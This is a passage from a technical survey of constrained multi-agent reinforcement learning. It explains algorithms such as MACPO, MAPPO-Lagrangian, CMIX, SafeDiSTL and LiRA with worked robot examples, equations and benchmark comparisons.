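*Attention Actor-Critic algorithm for Multi-Agent Constrained Co-operative Reinforcement Learning* (Parnika, Diddigi and colleagues, 2021) added an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give to information about each other agent. The critic for the objective and the critic for each constraint have separate weights because they may need different information. For example, a warehouse robot needs different information to find goods than to avoid collisions.

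### Updating one agent at a time

When several actors learn at once, changes that would each help on their own can cancel out. Suppose the table tilts slightly, and the robots earn 1 if exactly one of them corrects the tilt. They earn nothing if neither does, because the table stays tilted, or if both do, because it tips the other way. If neither is correcting the tilt now and only one robot starts correcting it, they gain 1, but if both start at once, they gain nothing.

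MACPO, the algorithm of Gu and colleagues, avoids this by updating the agents one after another, in a new random order at every iteration. The method relies on an identity for the advantage, which is the expected gain from taking a given action instead of following the current policy. For two agents, the advantage of a joint action splits into two parts:

$$A(s,a^1,a^2)=A^1(s,a^1)+A^2(s,a^1,a^2).$$

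The term $A^1$ is the gain from robot 1's action while robot 2 follows its old policy, and $A^2$ is the further gain from robot 2's action, given what robot 1 does. In the example, correcting the tilt has an advantage of 1 for robot 1. If robot 1 corrects it, correcting it too has an advantage of −1 for robot 2, so robot 2 keeps its old policy.

The agents can reuse the same data after each of these changes. If robot 1's new policy takes an action twice as often as its old one did, the algorithm doubles the weight of the recorded steps with that action when it updates robot 2.

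The updates must also keep each agent's own cost $c^i(s,a^i)$ within its limit $d^i$. Gu and colleagues bound the total effect on this cost of moving from a joint policy $\pi$ to a new one $\bar\pi$:

$$V_c^i(\bar\pi)\le V_c^i(\pi)+L_c^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i\sum_{h=1}^{N}D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_c^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $L_c^i$ is the change in cost that agent $i$'s new actions would cause if the team kept visiting the same states as before. $A_c^i$ is the cost advantage, and $D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in any state between an agent's old and new policies, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. An agent can therefore control its own cost through its own actions if every agent changes its policy only slightly.

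In practice, each agent solves a simplified problem for the change $x$ in its network's parameters:

$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^i(\pi)-d^i+b^\top x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top Hx\le\delta.$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, which the method treats as linear near the current policy. The last condition defines a trust region, the set of small changes for which this approximation should be reasonable. The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the average KL divergence grows as the parameters change.

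For a network with a single parameter, let $H=1$ and $\delta=0.02$, so $x$ must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose that increasing $x$ raises the reward and that each unit of $x$ adds 5 to the cost.

- An agent that is 0.5 below its limit chooses $x=0.1$, which uses up the slack.
- An agent that is 0.5 above its limit has to choose $x=-0.1$ and accept a lower reward.
- An agent that is 3 above its limit would need $x=-0.6$, which is outside the trust region, so its problem has no solution.

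When there is no solution, MACPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most within the trust region:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

In the example, this gives $x=-0.2$ and lowers the cost by 1. The agent repeats the step at later iterations until a solution exists again. Gu and colleagues give this formula only for agents with a single constraint.

Because the linear approximation can be wrong, the algorithm also tests each step on the recorded data. It shortens the step and tests again if the estimated reward does not improve or the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

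### A guarantee for a different algorithm

Gu and colleagues prove that the expected reward never falls from one iteration to the next and that every agent's constraint holds at every iteration:

$$V(\pi_{k+1})\ge V(\pi_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_c^i(\pi_k)\le d^i\quad\text{for all } k \text{ and } i.$$

The proof covers an idealised version of MACPO that uses the exact advantages in every state. Each agent maximises its expected advantage minus a penalty for changing its policy. Keeping the old policy is always allowed and gives this objective a value of zero, so no agent's update can lower the team's reward. The constraints hold because each agent may change its policy only as far as the cost bound permits, given its own limit and those of the other agents.

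The theorem needs a starting policy that meets all the constraints. The pseudocode allows unsafe starting policies, but the appendix guarantees a valid size for the first agent's trust region only if the current policy is safe.

Even from a safe start, the guarantee does not mean the team will find a good policy. The idealised algorithm uses the slack remaining under the other agents' limits to calculate how far an agent may move. If two agents use up their limits exactly, this distance is zero for every agent and no policy changes, even if a better joint policy exists. This matters because good policies often use a limit in full.

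The guarantee does not cover the practical algorithm, which replaces the largest KL divergence in any state with an average over sampled states and uses a trust region of fixed size $\delta$ instead of one calculated from the bound. In the MuJoCo experiments described below, the discount factor was 0.99 and $\delta$ was 0.0065. Even if no action changed an agent's expected cost by more than 1, $\nu^i$ would be 39,600, and one agent's update could raise the bound on the cost by 257. The total discounted cost in these tasks can never exceed 100, so the bound does not limit it.

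Sampling adds further errors. A batch in these experiments contained 16 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the cost limit in some tasks was 0.2 per episode. If a policy really causes an average of 0.3 incidents per episode, each independent and with a cost of 1, about 29% of batches would contain at most three incidents, and the policy would appear to meet the limit. The neural-network critics that estimate advantages also make errors. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an update can produce a policy that breaks a constraint, which is why MACPO needs the recovery step.

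Each constraint in the theorem applies to a single agent. A limit on the robots' combined use of charge can be put in this form by giving each robot a share of the limit. A constraint on tipping the table cannot, because tipping depends on what both robots do at the same moment.

### A penalty instead of a hard limit

Computing with the matrix $H$ is expensive because its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. MAPPO-Lagrangian, the other algorithm of Gu and colleagues, avoids it. The name refers to MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO without constraints. The new algorithm keeps the one-after-another updates but moves the cost constraint into the objective:

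$$A^{(\lambda)}=A-\lambda^i\,\big(A_c^i+V_c^i(\pi)-d^i\big).$$

An action now needs a reward advantage large enough to outweigh its cost advantage at the current multiplier. In place of the trust region, the algorithm uses the clipping rule of PPO. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The agent maximises the average of

$$\min\big\{\rho\,A^{(\lambda)},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A^{(\lambda)}\big\},$$

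where the clip function cuts $\rho$ off at 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely brings no further benefit in that update.

Each agent makes five passes over the data per iteration and adjusts its multiplier after each pass. Gu and colleagues note that five passes may be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training. More passes would reduce the resulting error but would not remove the duality gap that can arise when agents randomise independently.

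### The first benchmark

To test both algorithms, Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks in a physics simulator in which several agents each control part of one robot's body. In Ant 2×4, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot. The robot earns reward for moving and incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which its torso is within 1.8 metres of a wall or it has toppled over. In the HalfCheetah tasks, a two-legged robot has to keep its distance from a moving bomb. A second benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, uses robot arms that lift and stack objects or insert a peg into a hole.

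These costs depend on where the whole body ends up after a step, which every agent's joints affect. The benchmark therefore doesn't meet the theorem's assumption that an agent's cost depends only on its own action.

Gu and colleagues compared their two constrained algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with three unconstrained ones, MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, over five random seeds. Both constrained algorithms brought costs close to zero, even from unsafe starting policies, while the other three largely ignored the limits. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. HAPPO, which also updates its agents one after another, earned at least as much reward as every other method on all the tasks. MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more than MAPPO on the harder Ant tasks. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so this difference must come from how well the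 two methods learn.

### Limits on every step and on the average

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian limit expected total costs. *CMIX* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2021) combines such average constraints with peak constraints, which apply at every step. Its example is a vehicle network in which no connection may exceed a maximum delay and the average delay must stay below a limit.

CMIX builds on QMIX, a method in which each agent $i$ learns a value $Q_i(z_i,a_i)$ from its own observation $z_i$. A mixing network $f$ combines these into a value for the team:

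$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)=f\big(Q_1(z_1,a_1),\dots,Q_N(z_N,a_N);s\big),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0.$$

Because $f$ never falls when one agent's value rises, the team maximises its joint value if each agent chooses the action that maximises its own value. The agents can do this without communicating.

Constraints complicate the choice, since an action now has one value for the reward and another for each constraint. CMIX deals with this in several steps:

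1. It subtracts a large constant from the reward and from the margin of every average constraint whenever an action breaks a peak constraint. A margin is the amount by which a constraint holds.
2. It turns the objective into another average constraint by requiring the total reward to reach a target. The target follows a running average of the rewards that the team has earned.
3. It looks for the policy whose smallest margin is as large as possible.
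4. Each agent approximates this search locally by choosing a random mix of actions that maximises the smallest of its own expected margins.

The local choice can differ from the best choice for the team. Suppose agent 1 has a margin of 3 on the reward target and −1 on the cost limit, agent 2 has the reverse, and the mixing network adds values. The team's margins are then 2 and 2, so the team meets both the target and the limit. But each agent uses its own smallest margin, which is −1, and these add up to −2. CMIX therefore adds the squared difference between the two results to the training loss, to encourage value functions that make the local and joint problems agree.

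Liu, Geng and colleagues compared CMIX-M, which has a separate mixing network for each constraint, with CMIX-S, which has a single shared network. In a small grid game, the agents had to get past moving blockers without entering traps, while keeping the average cost of the cells they crossed to at most 0.3. After training, both versions almost never entered a trap, but only CMIX-M met the limit on average cost. Plain QMIX won in fewer steps but broke the constraints.

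In the second test, 30 to 60 vehicles each received data either directly from a base station or through a neighbouring vehicle. Only the two versions of CMIX met the peak and average limits on delay. CMIX-S earned more than CMIX-M, probably because several mixing networks are harder to train on a large problem.

CMIX has no guarantee comparable to the theorem for MACPO. Its peak constraints are also not strictly enforced, because the penalty for breaking the limit is finite and the agents learn about it by breaking the limit. *DePAint* (2023) handles the same two kinds of constraint with a decentralised algorithm.

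### The same methods as baselines

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian have become standard baselines, partly because the SafePO software library includes both. SafePO's velocity tasks use the same kind of robots as Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, but the cost comes from exceeding a speed limit. The default limit on the total cost per episode is 25.

Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, argue that many violations result from poor coordination, such as two robots entering the same space because neither knows what the other intends. Their method adds communication to a Lagrangian algorithm. At every step, each agent estimates the probability that it will incur a cost within the next eight steps. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the agent writes a message to a shared blackboard. The message gives a summary of the agent's state, its intended movement and whether it will give way. Other agents read up to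 three messages from agents in similar states before they act. The threshold adjusts itself so that agents write in about 5% of steps.

Patel and Truong trained each method for 3 million steps on four velocity tasks. The first two columns below show averages across the tasks, and the last two show ranges.

| Method | Best reward within the limit | Final cost | Peak cost | Test episodes over the limit |
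|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 | 3–4 | 0% |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 0–27 | 0–1% |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 | 126–154 | 29–45% |
| MAPPO, no constraint | 866 | 525 | 305–826 | 50–76% |

Co2PO's best reward within the limit was about 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. This advantage disappeared without the blackboard on the two velocity tasks that Patel and Truong examined, so the communication seems to help. But Co2PO violated the limit many times during training. Patel and Truong describe these violations as confined to early training, but they also report that Co2PO took 1.6 to 2.8 million of the 3 million training steps to reach feasibility. MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit from the first test onwards and left most of its allowance unused.

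In two harder tasks where several robots navigate around hazards, every method exceeded the cost limit of 25 in every test episode. Their final costs averaged between 47 and 87.

The results are also poor in a transport task from *SafeDiSTL*, where the agents must reach a goal while satisfying a shared constraint. With one obstacle, MACPO never reached the goal and met the constraint in only 9% of episodes. MAPPO-Lagrangian reached the goal in 34% of episodes and met the constraint in 33%, but did both in only 7%. If the two outcomes were independent, both would occur in about 11% of episodes, so the agents often satisfied the constraint by failing at the task. Plain MAPPO did both in 9% of episodes, which is no worse than MAPPO-Lagrangian given the variation between runs. With three obstacles, MAPPO-Lagrangian did both in only 2% of episodes.

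### What a final score leaves out

In the velocity tasks, the baselines had near-zero costs after 1 million steps. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) attributes this to policies that had not yet learned to move, since a robot that stands still meets the speed limit.

The amount of training changes the results considerably. On HalfCheetah 2×3, again with SafePO's implementations and a limit of 25, MAPPO-Lagrangian scored 791 after 1 million steps in Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments and 1,882 after 3 million in Patel and Truong's. MACPO scored 207 and 657, respectively. A final score therefore cannot show how much data a method needs without results at other amounts of training.

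Shmueli and Shperberg measure the need for data directly. Their own method, CA-MAMBA, uses real episodes to learn a simulator of the environment and each agent's cost, and trains the policies mainly on simulated episodes. The learned simulator underestimated costs by about a third in two of the cases they measured, so CA-MAMBA adjusts its multiplier according to the cost of real episodes.

CA-MAMBA was tested on battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit and the team's cost is mainly the number of units it loses. After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had lower costs than both baselines in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and cost limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian typically needed 10 to 20 times as many steps to match it in both cost and battles won. With 50 times as many, MAPPO-Lagrangian was ahead on both measures in 18 of the 24 cases, so CA-MAMBA's advantage is mostly that it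 learns in fewer steps.

All three methods often failed to meet the limits. Twelve of the 24 cases allowed some losses. Of these, CA-MAMBA met the limit in five after 100,000 steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian in five after 1 million steps and eight after 5 million, and MACPO in five after 5 million. Only MAPPO-Lagrangian ever met a limit of zero losses, in one battle after 2 million steps.

The multiplier had a large effect on these results. In a battle of eight units against eight, the team won 97% of episodes with a fixed multiplier of 1, and the average cost was 1.75. With a multiplier of 0, the cost rose to 5.28 and the team won only 63%, because lost units can no longer fight. With a multiplier of 5, the agents avoided combat and never won. The cost was then the maximum of 8, because surviving units also count toward the cost if the enemy is not defeated. A poor result for a Lagrangian baseline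 may therefore reflect its multiplier settings. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) allows for this by running MAPPO-Lagrangian with several learning rates for the multiplier, and also evaluates safety throughout training.

Final costs also may not reflect violations earlier in training. On Ant 2×4, CA-MAMBA finished with an average cost of 17.4, below the limit of 25, but 200,000 steps earlier its cost had been as high as 83. Patel and Truong report peak costs, which show whether a method broke the limit but not in how many episodes.

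## How is a shared cost divided among many agents?

When a limit applies to the whole team's cost, a Lagrangian method can scale that cost by one multiplier and subtract the result from every agent's reward. Suppose robot 2 drives into robot 1, which is standing still. The team's cost is 1, but this number doesn't show that only robot 2 moved. With a multiplier of 2, the learner subtracts 2 from both robots' rewards. Robot 1 becomes less likely to stand still in that place, although standing still did not cause the collision.

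Over enough episodes, this error averages out. If robot 2 crashes equally often whatever robot 1 does, its crashes add the same average penalty to all of robot 1's actions, so their ranking doesn't change. Until then, the other agents' accidents act as noise, which grows with the size of the team. If ten robots each have an accident with probability 0.1 per step, independently of one another, any one robot's nine teammates account for 90% of the variance in the team's cost.

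Size causes a second difficulty, because a central critic has to take in every agent's state and action.

### Charging by influence

*SafeDiSTL* assigns each agent a cost in proportion to its influence on the violation. In its transport task, three robots push a package towards a goal, and the team incurs a cost if the package comes too close to an obstacle. The cost of an episode is its worst violation, and the method adds this cost in increments at the steps where the violation reaches a new maximum. If the package is 1 cm too close, then 3 cm, then 2 cm, the increments $\Delta c_t$ are 1, 2 and 0.

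To divide a charge, the method differentiates a smoothed version of the violation with respect to each robot's action, through the simulated physics to the end of the episode. The size of this derivative is the robot's sensitivity $z_{i,t}$, which determines its share $w_{i,t}$ and its cost $\tilde c_{i,t}$:

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},\qquad \tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,w_{i,t}.$$

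If the three robots have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, a charge of 2 becomes 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which still average 2. The multiplier depends only on the undivided cost.

An agent can influence a violation without being to blame for it. In the collision above, the violation depends on the distance between the robots. If the robots are identical, a small push to either one changes that distance equally, so the method would assign them equal shares of the cost even though only robot 2 moved. Robot 1's share would be zero only if it were unable to move. According to the paper, the measure ignores the direction of an agent's influence, and the resulting updates are biased estimates of the gradient of the true team cost. The method therefore gives a more specific signal but introduces a systematic error.

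The transport experiment used six training runs per method and 500 test episodes per run. An episode counts as a safe success if the package reaches the goal and never violates the clearance limit. The table gives the percentage of safe successes, with the standard deviation across runs. The second row shows the best of four variants that divide the cost equally.

| Method | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
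|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6 ± 9.6 | 16.2 ± 11.0 | 3.5 ± 2.3 |
| Equal division, best variant | 5.6 ± 7.7 | 4.1 ± 4.0 | 0.6 ± 0.7 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 4.5 ± 0.9 | 2.2 ± 1.0 |
| MAPPO, no constraint | 8.8 ± 4.4 | 2.5 ± 1.3 | 1.0 ± 0.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The equal-division variants are the fairest comparison because, like SafeDiSTL, they share one policy network among the robots. MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO train a separate network for each robot. With one obstacle, the unequal division clearly helps. With three, SafeDiSTL's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian is within the variation between runs, and SafeDiSTL met the clearance limit in only 17% of episodes. Equal division met it in 50 to 71%, but mostly without delivering the package. Enforcing safety also lowered task success in the easiest setting, where SafeDiSTL reached the goal in 42% of episodes and unconstrained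 MAPPO in 76%.

Two further tasks give mixed evidence. In the first, four robots had to pass through narrow gaps while staying within radio range of one another. SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 44% of episodes, compared with 33% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and at most 12% for equal division. In the second, six regions controlled how much traffic they sent through a shared city centre. SafeDiSTL kept 71% of the unconstrained traffic flow while almost never overloading the centre, and MAPPO-Lagrangian kept 42%. But one equal-division variant kept 79% with about as few overloads, so the gain in traffic seems to come from penalising only violations that set a new maximum, not from the unequal shares.

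The method also needs a differentiable simulator. Contact between objects makes differentiation difficult, and estimating the derivatives by repeated simulation takes more computing time.

### Charging whoever can adjust most cheaply

The robot with the most influence may also be the one that loses the most by giving way. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, describe two robots that approach a narrow corridor, one with an urgent package and one on its way to collect a package. Either robot can prevent the collision by waiting, but the team loses less if the empty one waits. Their method, LiRA, learns each agent's share $\rho_i$ of the penalty, so that agent $i$ trains on

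$$r_i-N\lambda\rho_i\,c,\qquad \rho_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\rho_i=1,$$

where $c$ is the team's cost. Equal shares of $1/N$ give the ordinary Lagrangian. The common multiplier $\lambda$ still rises and falls with the total cost.

In a simplified version of an example in the paper, two robots would each draw 3 units of charge if there were no limit, but together they may draw only 4. A robot with share $\rho_i$ that draws $u_i$ units incurs a loss of $\tfrac12(3-u_i)^2$ and a penalty of $2\lambda\rho_i$ per unit, so its best choice is $u_i=3-2\lambda\rho_i$. Because the shares sum to 1, the two choices add up to $6-2\lambda$, which equals 4 when $\lambda=1$, whatever the shares are.

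If the two robots split the penalty equally, each draws 2 units. Suppose robot 2's work is three times as important to the team. The team's loss is then $\tfrac12+\tfrac32=2$. If robot 1 instead bears three quarters of the penalty, it draws 1.5 units and robot 2 draws 2.5. The total is still 4, but the team's loss falls to 1.5, the lowest possible.

The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by J. B. Rosen on games with shared constraints. Such games can have many equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice while keeping within the constraints. In Rosen's normalised equilibria, the agents' multipliers have fixed ratios, such as the 3 to 1 above. Cao and colleagues prove that each set of positive shares selects exactly one normalised equilibrium. As the shares change, the equilibrium moves smoothly and every binding cost stays at its limit, but the team's total reward can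 rise or fall. The proof assumes that each agent's reward is concave in its own choice, that the costs are convex, and that a further condition holds which makes the equilibrium unique. Neural-network policies do not satisfy these conditions.

The shares matter in this example because each robot maximises its own reward. If both robots maximised the team's weighted reward, equal shares and a common multiplier of 1.5 would lead them to draw 1.5 and 2.5 units. LiRA is therefore most relevant to teams whose members train on separate rewards.

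To learn the shares, LiRA makes several copies of the agents partway through training and trains each copy for a few updates. It estimates how a change in the shares would affect the copies' total reward, both directly and through the data that the changed policies collect. It then discards the copies, adjusts the shares and resumes training the real agents. In the main experiment on buildings, LiRA trained eight copies for two updates each, then trained the real agents for ten updates.

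The table compares LiRA with equal shares on four tasks. The rewards are means with standard deviations over three training runs, or six for driving. Each task has its own units. The inventory task has two limits, and the table shows the cost for the one that is harder to meet.

| Task | Agents | Reward, equal shares | Reward, LiRA | Cost, equal shares | Cost, LiRA | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
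| Cooling buildings | 3 | −16.9 ± 3.0 | −14.5 ± 1.7 | 28.4 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Inventory | 400 | −596 ± 5 | −591 ± 4 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.4 |
| Harvesting | 7 | 42.7 ± 12.2 | 50.3 ± 2.5 | 33.2 | 36.8 | 68 |
| Driving | 4 | 49.7 ± 22.2 | 64.3 ± 20.0 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 1 |

LiRA earned the most in every task, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In harvesting, the team stayed far below the limit, so the multiplier should fall to zero, and the shares then have no effect. In the building task, LiRA met the limit on average, but the standard deviation of its cost was 7.5, so at least one of the three runs must have exceeded the limit.

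The building results also depend on LiRA's settings. Cao and colleagues tried six other settings on the same three runs, and three of the six earned less than equal shares did. The table shows the best of the seven settings, so LiRA's advantage may partly reflect that choice.

One episode from this task shows where the gain came from. Two buildings were cooling too much, and LiRA gave them 40% and 39% of the penalty. They then cooled less, which saved electricity and made them more comfortable. A fully trained agent would have stopped overcooling anyway, because doing so improves its own reward, so here the shares corrected agents that were still learning rather than choosing among equilibria.

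Giving every agent its own multiplier does not alone divide a shared cost among them. The buildings' separate multipliers started equal and responded to the same total cost, so they stayed equal throughout training.

### One model for every pair

Both methods still need central training. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) reduces the size of the central training problem by assuming that rewards and costs are sums over pairs of agents. A collision, for instance, involves two particular robots. Ten agents with 25 actions each have about $10^{14}$ joint actions, but only 45 pairs with 625 joint actions each.

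Their method, CG-CMARL, learns two functions for each pair, one for future reward and one for future cost, and combines them as

$$Q_R=Q_R^{\text{reward}}-\lambda\,Q_R^{\text{cost}},$$

where $R$ is the pair. Suppose one joint action has a reward value of 10 and a cost of 5, and another has a reward value of 9 and a cost of 1. The second is better whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. Because the multiplier enters only at this point, one can change it after training without learning the functions again.

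All pairs share one neural network, so the number of models does not depend on team size. The network's input does grow with the team, because it lists the positions of all the landmarks the team has to reach.

The agents still have to choose actions that suit all their pairs. They do this with an algorithm called Max-Sum:

1. For each of its possible actions, an agent receives from each pair the highest value that the pair could achieve if the partner responded well.
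2. The agent adds up the values from its other pairs and sends the total back, so that the pair can take these commitments into account.
3. After ten such rounds, the agent takes the action with the highest total.

This takes time proportional to $N^2$ per round. It finds the best joint action if the graph of pairs has no loops. When every agent is paired with every other, the graph has loops in any team of three or more, so the result is only approximate.

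The paper's bound on the error in the learned value function adds up separate sources:

$$\|\hat Q-Q^*\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{MS}}}{1-\gamma}+O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)+\varepsilon_{\text{NN}}.$$

The first term comes from splitting the problem into pairs. Each pair's reward function assumes that both agents will later do what is best for that pair, but an agent in nine pairs cannot do this for all nine. The error $\beta$ is zero if no agent belongs to more than one pair. The other terms are the errors from Max-Sum, from having only $n$ samples, and from the neural network. The bound links each error to the part of the design that causes it, but it doesn't give the size of $\beta$ in a given problem.

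The theory also assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, so it covers robots that must avoid one another but not robots that carry a table together. It relies on a zero duality gap, which may not hold for agents that randomise independently. The cost function predicts what would happen if the agents later ignored costs, but they consider costs at every step. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees therefore do not strictly apply to the policy the agents follow.

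CG-CMARL was tested with 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents that had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding. With three agents and multipliers between 0.05 and 1, a single trained model covered 70 to 82% of the landmarks at a safety rate of 93 to 99%. None of the five baselines, which included MAPPO-Lagrangian, did as well on both measures. With a multiplier near zero, the agents collided more and covered fewer landmarks, because several of them went to the same one. With a multiplier of 5 or more, they moved erratically to avoid one another and sometimes collided as a result. With ten agents, MAPPO covered about as many landmarks as CG-CMARL at some settings, but MAPPO's results varied more.

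Teams of more than four used smaller robots, so the larger teams did not face a more crowded space. The experiments also provide little evidence about meeting a fixed limit. The limit in training was zero collisions. No policy can have fewer, so the theory's requirement of some slack under the limit is not met, and the multiplier can rise but never fall. For the tests, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues set the multiplier by hand.

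### Agreeing on a price without a centre

CG-CMARL averages the agents' multipliers centrally during training. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, let each agent keep its own copy of the multiplier and exchange it only with its neighbours in a communication network. The team's average cost must not exceed a limit $b$, but agent $n$ observes only its own cost, whose running average is $\hat G_n$. It updates its multiplier by

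$$\lambda_n\leftarrow\Big[\sum_m \xi_{nm}\lambda_m+\alpha\,(\hat G_n-b)\Big]_\Lambda .$$

The weights $\xi_{nm}$ average the agent's multiplier with those of its neighbours, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the brackets keep the result within a permitted range $\Lambda$.

Suppose two robots have a limit of 2 units on their average use. Robot 1 uses 3 and robot 2 uses 1, so the team is at its limit. If the robots didn't average their multipliers, robot 1's would keep rising and robot 2's would keep falling. With a step size of 0.1, multipliers that both start at 0.5 move to 0.6 and 0.4. At the next update, averaging returns both to 0.5 before the same steps move them apart. The difference stays at twice the step size, so it approaches zero as the step size does.

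Kahe and Kebriaei prove this consensus in general. On average, each round of averaging shrinks the disagreement by a constant factor, while the new costs add disagreement proportional to the step size. The agents also average the parameters of their critics, which estimate the team's combined cost. The method is only partly distributed, because every agent has to observe the common state and everyone's actions.

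They also prove that the policies and multipliers converge to an equilibrium of the update rules, and that the limits hold at that equilibrium if the final multipliers are strictly inside the permitted range. A multiplier at the top of the range may mean that even the largest permitted value is too small to enforce the limit. But the paper's definition of an equilibrium appears to be stricter than the team's limit, because it requires every agent's own cost to equal $b$ when the multipliers are strictly inside the range. The robots that use 3 and 1 units do not meet this requirement, although averaging keeps their multipliers steady. The proof treats the effect of averaging as negligible, but in this example it exactly offsets the difference in costs. It is therefore unclear whether the theorem covers teams whose members use unequal amounts.

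Other distributed methods give each agent its own limit. The agents still need one another's multipliers, because one agent's actions can raise another's cost. In 2021, Lu and colleagues proved a rate of convergence for agents that exchange information only with their neighbours. According to Kahe and Kebriaei, this method assumes similar agents and makes their policies converge to a common one. In 2023, Ying and colleagues introduced a method that uses data only from nearby agents, which keeps it practical for large networks.

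Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend this approach in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*. They point out that the earlier method requires every agent to know all the multipliers, which could reveal private information. In their version, each agent sends its true multiplier and policy parameters only to its immediate neighbours. It estimates other agents' multipliers and parameters from values passed along the network, and these estimates converge to the true values.

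Each agent's policy can also depend on the states and policy parameters of agents up to $\kappa_p$ links away. The agent improves its policy using only rewards from agents up to $\kappa+2\kappa_p$ links away. This works because influence takes time to spread through the network, and discounting makes later rewards less important. The gradient error is of order $\gamma^{(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p}$ when $\kappa+1$ is a multiple of $\kappa_p$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\kappa_p=1$, this power of $\gamma$ is 0.53 for $\kappa=5$ and falls below 0.1 only at $\kappa=21$. The test network of 25 radio transmitters is too small to show much of this effect, since no two transmitters are more than four links apart and even the smallest setting includes rewards from up to three links away.

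### What convergence to a stationary point means

All these distributed methods come with guarantees of convergence to an equilibrium or a stationary point, where no small change in the policy parameters improves the Lagrangian. A much better policy may still exist. Suppose two robots earn 1 if both lift the table by its short sides, 10 if both lift it by its long sides, and nothing if they choose differently. If they lift by the long sides with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is

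$$(1-p)(1-q)+10pq.$$

At $p=q=0$, a small increase in either probability lowers the reward, because the robots then sometimes choose differently from each other. This is a stationary point with a reward of 1, although 10 is possible. A near-optimality guarantee would exclude this outcome.

A stationary point may also violate the limits. In the earlier coin example, every policy is stationary at a multiplier of $1/3$, including the one that always cleans, which breaks the limit. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers stationarity in the policy but not in the multipliers, and they leave the rate at which violations shrink to future work.

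The theorem also covers only the best iteration, not the last. With high probability, at least one of the first $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ iterations produces a nearly stationary policy, apart from the error caused by ignoring distant agents. Each iteration uses on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ simulated runs, so the total is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$. Ying and colleagues prove a stronger result for their method, which finds a point that is nearly stationary in both the policy and the multipliers with about $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ samples. Such a point can also be far from the best feasible policy.

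### Treating a large team as a crowd

Stronger guarantees are possible if the agents are identical and affect one another only through averages. A driver on a motorway, for example, may care how many cars are ahead but not which ones. In a large team of such agents, the share in each state changes almost predictably, as it does for identical restless bandits. A planner can replace the $N$-agent problem with a single problem whose state is this distribution, called the mean field.

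In 2022, Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri proved that this approximation also works under constraints. For agents with $S$ states and $A$ actions each, the error is of order

$$e=\frac{\sqrt S+\sqrt A}{\sqrt N}.$$

The $\sqrt A$ term disappears if rewards, costs and transitions do not depend on how the team's actions are distributed. The paper also gives a learning algorithm that solves the original constrained problem to within an error of order $e$, using on the order of $e^{-6}$ samples.

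For cleaning robots with five states and four actions, $e$ is about 0.42 with 100 robots and 0.042 with 10,000, before multiplying by the constants in the theorem. Halving the error takes four times as many robots and about 64 times as many samples.

The approach avoids the question of how to divide the cost, because agents in the same situation follow the same policy and incur the same cost. But it does not suit teams where it matters which agents are next to each other. For example, a robot that stops in a doorway blocks the robots behind it, and the team's average state does not identify them.

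## Why can the Lagrangian method fail for a team?

A Lagrangian method searches for the best multipliers and uses them to find the best allowed policy. Theory supports this for a single agent. But when the members of a team randomise independently, the best multipliers may imply a reward that no allowed policy can earn, and a method that uses them may break a limit at every iteration.

### Why one agent has no duality gap

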